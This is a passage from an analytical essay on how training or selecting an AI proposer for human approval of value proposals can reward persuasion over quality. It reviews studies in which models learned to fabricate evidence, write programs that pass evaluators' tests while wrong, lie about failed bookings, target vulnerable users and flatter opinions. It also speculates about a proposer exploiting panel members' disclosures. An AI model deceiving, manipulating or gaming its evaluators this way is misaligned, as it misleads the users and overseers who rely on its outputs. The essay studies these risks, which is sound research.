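| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. If it is treated as constant, the table also shows where the extra approval went. An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one, so the change in the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved is

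(change in approval + change in error rate) / 2.

For programming, approved wrong programs rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so nearly all the additional approval went to wrong programs. For questions, with the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. When answering questions, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, one model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and convinced the evaluator. The trained models also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. They contradicted themselves less often, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder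 to spot.

Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. One program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. They contained fewer of the slips evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' extra errors. A proposer trained on a panel's votes could similarly learn which hard cases panels tend to raise, and write clauses that handle only those.

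As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. In question answering, the model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its explanations were unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure". A proposer trained only on quality might likewise produce good clauses that a panel rejects.

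### A failed replication

The models in this study had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found a more serious problem. The reward models for questions were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The software also cut the passages so short for the model in training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming problems were cut off too. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered questions with the same letter about 98% of the time.

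They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and did not retest the task-specific reward or the programming result in the same way. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the study greatly overstates how much ordinary training does so. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators also work with incomplete information.

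The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the critique suggests a different cause. Being right is a good way to earn the reward when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, but if neither has the necessary information, the model can improve only its argument.

A reward model that scores the override clause is partly in the second situation, because it receives the clause and the explanation but not the conversations in which an assistant will apply the clause. However, missing information alone may not cause harm. When Chandna and colleagues brought back the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test whether people found that model's arguments more convincing.

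### Models trained to win votes and sales

Campaign statements are closer to value proposals than reading questions are, because they ask people to accept a position. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write election campaign statements, product sales pitches, and social media posts about news articles. The models worked from real biographies, product descriptions and articles, and were instructed to stay truthful.

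For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the version most of them chose, which amounts to best-of-n with n = 2 followed by training. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked the outputs for several kinds of harmful content. With text feedback, the share of outputs flagged for each kind changed as follows.

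| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

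The trained models won 53% to 55% of the simulated votes against their untrained versions. In one statement, the model described its candidate as a defender of the Constitution before training, and afterwards wrote that he opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute rates in its table. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract also pairs results from different models, a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama and a 22.3% increase in disinformation from Qwen.

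El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading product claims increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. The more consistent effect in politics was therefore a change of framing, which a check for false statements could easily miss.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated customers. Training a proposer on a simulated panel might therefore also make its drafts more appealing to a real one. But El and Zou tested only sales pitches on people, and the simulated audience could not look up the facts.

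### Manipulating the users who reward it

A model with information about its readers can adapt to each one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

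The researchers deliberately simulated users who might reward harmful behaviour, for example by liking a chatbot that encouraged their drug use. The model had already undergone safety training, but it learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when an error had prevented it, and to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

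In another version of the personal-problems setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while treating the other 98% appropriately. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A proposer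 could similarly learn to steer the panel away from awkward questions if a developer removed every false explanation of the override clause from its training data.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that an overseer could approve or reject an AI's internal steps. A proposer might reason that a frightening story would help the panel take users' safety seriously, and an overseer might agree.

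These results show what training can produce when some feedback rewards harm, but they don't measure how many real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't target them individually. A panel that explains its objections before each resubmission reveals more about its members. For example, after one member mentions a relative's suicide attempt, the model could open its next explanation of the override clause with a similar case.

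### Sycophancy

Agreeing with people is a simpler way to win their approval. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing their opinions. According to Williams and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows this tendency and gives some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to it. It remains unclear how much of the tendency comes from the text that models learn from before this training.

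In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they write that training on user feedback has taught models in real products to mislead people. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how questions like its title affect 106 language models, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 documents the withdrawal and a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

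The way a user phrases an opinion makes a large difference to how sycophantic a model is. *SWAY* (2026) scores each model's sycophancy on differently worded prompts about personal conflicts. When users stated their opinion plainly and with medium commitment, Mistral scored 0.68, Llama 0.64, Gemma 0.42 and three Claude models about 0.2. When users put it as a question with the same commitment, Mistral's score fell to 0.52, and the Claude models scored between 0.01 and 0.13. But Claude Opus scored 0.51 when users phrased their opinion as an instruction with high commitment.

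Panel members could therefore get different help from the same model depending on how they phrase their concerns. If a member says that the override clause is paternalistic, a sycophantic proposer may agree and weaken the clause, even if she has overlooked people in crisis. The proposer is more likely to make the case for keeping the clause if she asks whether it is paternalistic. Sycophancy can thus lower *V* through revision, without the proposer persuading anyone of anything new.

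Training a model to be friendly may also make it more sycophantic. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Raters will often prefer a warm explanation, so selecting for their approval could increase sycophancy even if none of them wants a model that always agrees.

### How persuasive current models are

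The training experiments above used fairly small models. Leading commercial models persuade people well when simply prompted to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were told to persuade by providing information.

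The AI systems moved participants about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters improved to 9.7 after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this gain could easily be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

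The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants rarely noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

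Not all 13 points should count as *P*, because some participants learned relevant facts, and a change of mind based on those could survive further study. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so participants were not screening out the inaccurate ones. A proposer could probably gain votes for the override clause by adding thirty more reasons to its explanation, including weak or false ones, because the panel would have no time to check them.

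Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A panel that votes straight after a persuasive conversation could therefore adopt a clause that its members would support less strongly by the following year. The drop in support alone wouldn't show that the vote was a mistake, because people also forget good reasons.

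In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, so the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions. But participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who heard only one side and had little at stake. A panel that takes its task seriously and also hears from critics may be harder to persuade.

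### Value questions have no answer key

Wen and colleagues could calculate a false approval rate because they knew which answers were wrong. Nobody has a list of correct answers for value proposals, so if a panel accepts the override clause, a researcher can't look up whether it should have.

Parts of an explanation can still be checked. A fact-checker could verify a claim about how often people regret cancelling medical appointments, and a developer could train a model on the clause and see whether it behaves as predicted. This would catch invented evidence and wrong forecasts, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant ought to resist when the woman cancels her check-ups.

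Researchers can also test for inconsistency without knowing the right answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests models including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs of prompts that describe the same personal conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells each party that the other is at fault is adapting its verdict to whoever asks. A developer could similarly have a proposer explain the override clause to one person who wants protection and another who wants obedience. If it assures both that the assistant will do as they wish, at least one explanation is misleading. A proposer could pass this test and still be promoting a bad clause.

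The approvers' considered judgement, *V*, is the closest substitute for an answer key. A researcher could ask people to study each draft for a week, count the drafts they reject as bad, and count how many of those an ordinary panel had approved. The result would depend on where the researcher drew the line between good and bad drafts, and on whether the week of study corrected the panel's mistakes.

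Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts are bad and the panel approves 30 of the bad ones, a false approval rate of 60%. If reviewers who study the drafts for a week still mistake 15 of those 30 for good ones, they will identify only 35 bad drafts, 15 of which the panel approved, so the measured rate will be 43%. This rate falls as the explanations become more persuasive to the reviewers, and it would be zero if the reviewers missed every bad draft that the panel approved.

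## The Habermas Machine, which picks statements by predicted endorsement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that resembles the drafting loop more closely than the training experiments above do. It writes statements on behalf of a group and keeps the ones that members will probably endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The team named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

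### The simulated election

Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members did not talk to each other. Each wrote a private opinion, 65 words long on average, and the system turned these opinions into a group statement.

First, a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained this model on group statements that earlier participants rated highly.

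A smaller model then predicted how each member would rank the candidates. Tessler and colleagues call it a personalised reward model, because it scores a candidate for one person at a time, using what that person wrote. They fitted its scores to earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers statement *a* to statement *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*))),

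where *s* is that person's score for a statement. A statement with a one-point lead wins the comparison 73% of the time.

Finally, the system held a simulated election among the 16 candidates using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If there is no such statement, further rules decide the outcome.

The researchers ran this procedure several times and had the real members rank the winning statements. The same voting rule picked the group's statement from those rankings. Members then wrote critiques, which the system used to draft and select revised statements, and the group voted again. The drafts were therefore subject to all three forms of selection pressure: training on well-rated statements, choice among candidates, and revision after criticism.

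The vague override clause, "support what the user truly wants", can win such an election even when most members want something definite. Suppose a panel of five ranks it against two clear versions. Two members want the assistant to warn the user once and then comply, two want it to refuse, and all four put the vague version second. If the fifth member ranks the vague version first, it beats each clear version by three votes to two and wins.

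### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

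These mediators were not professionals, and each had one attempt at a statement, while the machine could choose from 16 drafts. Suppose single drafts by people and by the machine were equally popular on average. By the best-of-n calculation used earlier, the machine would still win 56% of the time if the score it used to choose among drafts had a correlation of only about 0.12 with members' real preferences.

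The high endorsement seems to have come mostly from selecting statements through a simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, citing tests with parts of the system removed. The reward model behind the election was small and already dated, but it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

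The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and participants rated longer statements higher. After the researchers controlled for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. The paper's main text reports this control only for agreement, so length may explain some of the 56%.

The researchers also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements. These judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The statements did not summarise the judges' own opinions,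 so their ratings are some evidence that selection for endorsement improved the writing, but not that it made the summaries fairer.

In the three main rounds of experiments, 64% to 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. To test whether people simply like a text more after working on it, the researchers had another 245 participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which received the critiques. Participants preferred that version's statements. The critiques therefore supplied useful information, though the result doesn't establish whether the machine addressed the objections or only used wording that avoided them.

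### Changes of position

Tessler and colleagues trained the machine only to win endorsement, but participants' own positions on the questions also moved. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points over a session. In the first round of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

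Reading other people's views was not enough to cause this. A further 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their level of agreement did not change.

However, the effect does not seem to require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when their human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Perhaps any statement that a group likes can bring its members' views closer together. Participants who agreed more strongly with the final statement also moved further towards the others' starting positions, though the movement may have caused the agreement as much as it resulted from it.

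A group statement can change someone's mind by organising scattered reasons into a better argument, which would inform them. It can also do so because it is fluent, or because people hesitate to disagree with something labelled the group's opinion. The control experiment doesn't separate these explanations, since it removed the argument, the wording and the label together. Researchers could test the label's effect by presenting the same statement to some people as the group's opinion and to others as one participant's. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is evidence against open pressure but weaker evidence against persuasion they might not notice.

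If the machine was biased towards one side, it could have shifted opinion in many separate groups the same way. The best test of this was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero, and views on Brexit did not change.

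To look for bias, Tessler and colleagues used an embedding model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They counted how many of the machine's statements were on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. Groups that received more such statements did not move significantly further towards agreement. They conclude that bias in the model did not drive the shifts.

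This is decent evidence against a crude slant, but the estimated effect was positive and too imprecise to rule out a moderate slant. The measure is also rough. When applied to participants' own opinions, it explained 41% of the variation in the positions they reported. Most importantly, it records which side a statement takes but little about its arguments. For example, a statement scored exactly in the middle could still include the best argument for releasing prisoners and the weakest one against.

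The researchers measured positions immediately after each session, so the study does not show whether the changes lasted. Most of the changes that Hackenburg and colleagues found did not last. The machine did not check facts, and the assembly had no expert testimony, so participants could agree on a mistaken view.

The study also does not measure *V*, but this omission matters less for a group statement than it would for a value proposal. A group statement is supposed to express what its members can agree on, so their agreement is part of what makes it good. An override clause has to work for users in situations the panel never discussed, and five people may agree on a clause that works badly.

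### Endorsement as a goal

Several critics think endorsement is the wrong goal even for a group statement. Zaghouani (2026) reviews their arguments in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, in which people must be free to speak for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object that such systems take politics out of public decisions and hide how the text was produced. According to Zaghouani, these criticisms share the view that participants also need to be able to trace, contest and change how a statement represents them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends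 on.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They suggest that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view, and that a statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as an aid to discussion, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret as a vote. If a panel member approves the override clause because everyone had a fair hearing, her approval is weak evidence that she wants assistants to follow it.

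Zaghouani proposes selecting statements by a broader score:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how much it leaves out important critiques. Participants' representatives would help set limits on the weights before the discussion. An override clause that ignored the woman who wants to cancel her check-ups would lose points under this score if someone had raised her case.

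But the three new terms all measure similarity between texts. A clause that lets the assistant refuse her request "while recognising that some users no longer want treatment" might score well on all of them without giving her anything. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any passage that misrepresents them, and would regenerate the statement without a given contribution to test whether that contribution had mattered. These checks would be harder to satisfy with a token phrase, but nobody has tested the proposal yet.

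Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who developed the machine, warn that selecting for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance" in large groups. The statements were informative in groups of five, but a thousand people have less in common. A summary of a thousand opinions would also be hard to check, since the model could have invented some of them.

One suggested remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but repeated selection could remove objections. If two people at every table oppose the override clause, and each table's statement includes only what most of its members share, an objection held by 200 people disappears at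 the first stage.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also want participants to see and correct the reward model's predictions about them. They stress that the machine's output is a proposal for people to criticise, approve or reject. They acknowledge that the system relies on sincere opinions and that participants might learn to misstate theirs to influence the result. People can also sway such systems by inserting instructions for the model into the text they submit, a weakness Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

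### Choosing from unlimited alternatives

In the original procedure, each simulated election had 16 candidates and the group ranked four winners, but a language model could write any number of other statements. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, examine how many drafts are enough and how to choose among them. They object to the Schulze method because it follows majorities. If a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins when a slight majority prefers it. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the Habermas Machine's statements did give weight to their opinions (0.29 at first and 0.36 after the critiques), but an average doesn't guarantee any weight to a particular minority's opinions.

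Chooi and colleagues prefer a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives every group of voters a power to block drafts in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a fraction *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than

1 − *t* + ε

of the drafter's possible output to that statement. With ε at 0, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to it. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement therefore measures how far the statement falls short of common ground.

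In their method for finding a statement that nobody can block, the drafter writes a large set of statements, and randomly chosen voters take turns deleting the one they like least until one remains. The number of drafts needed grows roughly with 1/ε². By their formula, a 95% guarantee at ε = 0.1 takes about 10,800 drafts. No panel could read that many, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would probably have to predict people's choices with a model, as the Habermas Machine does.

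Much smaller samples did well in simulations where gpt-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote 100 statements on each topic. The voting rules had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, the shortfall averaged 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. Choosing the statement with the most first preferences averaged 0.087, which was worse than picking at random.

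The researchers also gave a language model the 20 statements and the voters' rankings and had it write a new statement. The new statement's shortfall on abortion was 0.003 for the general population but 0.198 when all the voters were conservatives, slightly worse than a random choice. Statements that a model writes as common ground may therefore fail for groups whose views differ from those it predicts. A language model simulated all the preferences, so real voters might behave differently.

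A veto protects minorities better than a majority vote does, but it doesn't remove the incentive for vagueness. On the panel of five, the two members who want refusal make up 40% of the voters, so they can block a clause if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They can block the clause that requires compliance because they prefer the other two drafts, two-thirds of the total, to it. The two who want compliance can block the refusal clause in the same way, but nobody can block the vague clause, "support what the user truly wants".

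Blocking power also depends on what the drafter tends to write. If 90% of its drafts let the assistant refuse requests, the 30% of a panel who want obedience can block only the drafts they consider worst, and most of the rest will still allow refusal. Chooi and colleagues recognise that voters need to find the drafter's range of output broadly acceptable.

### Agents that rank statements for people

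*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where users don't have to read or rank the statements. An AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

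Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was replacing the user's. If so, agreement among agents would be poor evidence that people agree.

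Low and colleagues also had two language models compare the platform's winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways. The winners were the most representative but not very practical, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers infer a trade-off between representativeness and practicality, because a statement that names a person responsible or a deadline gives some agents a reason to object.

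The evidence for this is mixed. One judge found the specific statement much less representative than an ordinary summary by a single model, while the other found it much more representative. The platform's winning statements were also slightly more practical than the ordinary summary, so selection by ranking had not made them unusually bland. The comparison covered only ten discussions.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion revised one. An override clause could win on such a platform with support from dozens of agents whose users had never read it.

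## Message testing in politics and the neutral testing of ballot questions

Political campaigns chose their wording by testing it on voters long before language models could draft text. Their experience shows how much approval this kind of selection adds when real people are the judges. Some countries also test the wording of referendum questions, but they do so to find and remove anything that favours one answer.

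### How message testing works

A campaign decides what it wants to change, such as people's votes or their support for a policy, then writes several versions of a message, tests them on people, and uses the one that moves opinion most. FrameWorks Institute's *Unrigging the Tax System* (2026) describes an example. To help tax-reform organisers, the institute and a partner organisation agreed on target outcomes, adapted ways of talking about a "rigged" system from earlier research, and compared them in a survey experiment.

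The trial can be a focus group, in which a moderator discusses the versions with a handful of people. Focus groups show why people react as they do and often supply new phrases, but are too small to measure modest differences. The trial can also be a randomised survey, in which each respondent sees one version or an unrelated message, assigned at random, and then answers questions. Each version's effect is estimated by comparing the average answers of people who saw it with those of people who saw the unrelated message. Keeping the version with the largest effect is best-of-n selection with people as the scorers.

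### The "death tax" and the climate memo

The United States has an estate tax on the property people leave when they die, but only if the estate is large. About 50,500 estates owed the tax in 2001, or 2% of that year's deaths, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *I was framed!*. Opponents called it the "death tax", which sounds like something everyone has to pay. A blog post on Big Think traces the label to focus groups run by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz. Congress voted in 2001 to phase the tax out.

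Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro described the campaign to repeal the estate tax in a 2005 book, *Death by a Thousand Cuts*. *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax* (Birney, Graetz and Shapiro, 2006), a later analysis of the polls, describes how campaigners used public opinion strategically. Presenting repeal as a matter of fairness appealed both to people's principles and to mistaken ideas about their own interests. Only support based on those mistaken ideas belongs to *P*, because someone who thinks it wrong to tax any inheritance may still think so after learning that she will never owe the tax.

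It's less clear that the label did much, and a tested phrase's fame is poor evidence that it changed many minds. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *framing massively overrated* (2014) quotes an argument that framing wasn't very important even here. That argument cites an experiment in the 2002 American National Election Study. Brian Schaffner and Mary Layton Atkinson compared the two names in their own experiment and found that the choice of name could influence what people believed about the tax. Both findings could be right if many people disliked the tax under either name and the label mainly confused them about who pays it.

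In a memo on the environment that became public in 2003, Luntz also advised Republicans to say "climate change" instead of "global warming", because it sounded less frightening, and to keep stressing scientific uncertainty. Stressing uncertainty would mislead people more than changing the name, because someone who hears mainly about the open questions can't tell how much scientists already agree on. Luntz said in 2019 that he had been wrong about the issue.

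### Words for policies already chosen

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians often use polls to find words for policies they have already chosen, rather than to choose policies. They call this "crafted talk". Their main cases are Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care and the congressional Republicans' programme under Newt Gingrich.

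Political campaigns can use polls to choose a policy or only to choose how to present it. Similarly, tests of a value proposal can vary the clause itself or only its explanation. OpenAI's automated loop for amending its Model Spec was closer to using polls to choose policy, because it tested changes to the rules themselves.

One objection to Jacobs and Shapiro's thesis is that Clinton's plan failed, so crafted talk can't be very powerful. They can answer that his opponents crafted their messages too. Another is that policy often moves with public opinion over the years, and they accept that politicians follow voters more closely as an election approaches. Testing can also be innocent, as when a politician who has chosen a policy on its merits tests explanations to find one that people understand. A proposer may do the same for a good clause that a panel keeps misreading.

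### How much testing gains

The best measurements come from Swayable, a technology company that tests adverts for political campaigns. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed all 146 of its experiments on video adverts for or against a candidate in the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments covered 617 adverts from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, campaigns could not leave out unfavourable results. Some of the researchers worked for Swayable or had a financial interest in it, but the company gave the others its raw data and permission to publish whatever they found.

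Each respondent watched an advert or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers separated real differences between adverts from sampling noise. The last column below uses the earlier best-of-n calculation and assumes that the adverts' effects follow a bell curve and that the test measures them perfectly.

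| Election | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected effect of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

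Real tests achieve less than the last column suggests. In the 2020 races below the presidency, about 350 people saw each advert. If each measured effect had a standard error of 1 point, the best-scoring of ten adverts would have an expected true effect of 1.5 points instead of 2.0. A campaign that trusted the measured score would also overestimate the advert's effect, as regressional Goodhart predicts.

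These differences are small, but across the three sets of races the standard deviation averaged about half the mean effect, so an advert could easily be 50% better than average. Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much testing adverts would help a Senate campaign. They assumed that advertising normally costs $200 per extra vote, that an advert costs $15,000 to make, and that each test respondent costs $2.50. With $1 million to spend, testing raised the campaign's gain from 5,000 votes to about 6,600. With $5 million, it raised the gain from 25,000 to about 40,200, because a richer campaign can test more adverts on more people and then show the best one to a larger audience. Under these assumptions, campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing.

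The features of past successful adverts were a poor guide to which new ones would succeed. Student coders labelled each advert's features, such as its tone, its messenger, and whether it tried to make viewers angry. Only one of 39 possible patterns recurred across elections. Pushier adverts made viewers like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably change votes, and the coders often disagreed about which adverts were pushy. According to the corrected figures, the main features together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, and none of it in one set of races.

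Individual adverts were more predictable. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which other researchers had retested policy adverts after six months, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again. Testing therefore seems to find messages that work for a while without producing general rules about what persuades. This makes it hard to police a proposer with a list of forbidden techniques, because what wins over one panel may fail with the next, and a proposer that learns from each panel's votes doesn't need a general theory of persuasion.

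Swayable reports in *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. It also argues that the top 10% of adverts can persuade on any topic. Ranking adverts by measured success would partly produce this result anyway, because the top tenth on every topic includes some adverts that scored well by chance.

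All these effects were measured in people who had just watched the advert, and effects in real elections are much smaller. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman concluded from 49 field experiments that campaign contact almost never persuades many voters in a general election between a Republican and a Democrat. Hewitt and colleagues put an advert's effect in the field at roughly a hundredth of its effect in a survey. Their simulation assumes that good and bad adverts lose the same proportion of their effect, which nobody has tested directly.

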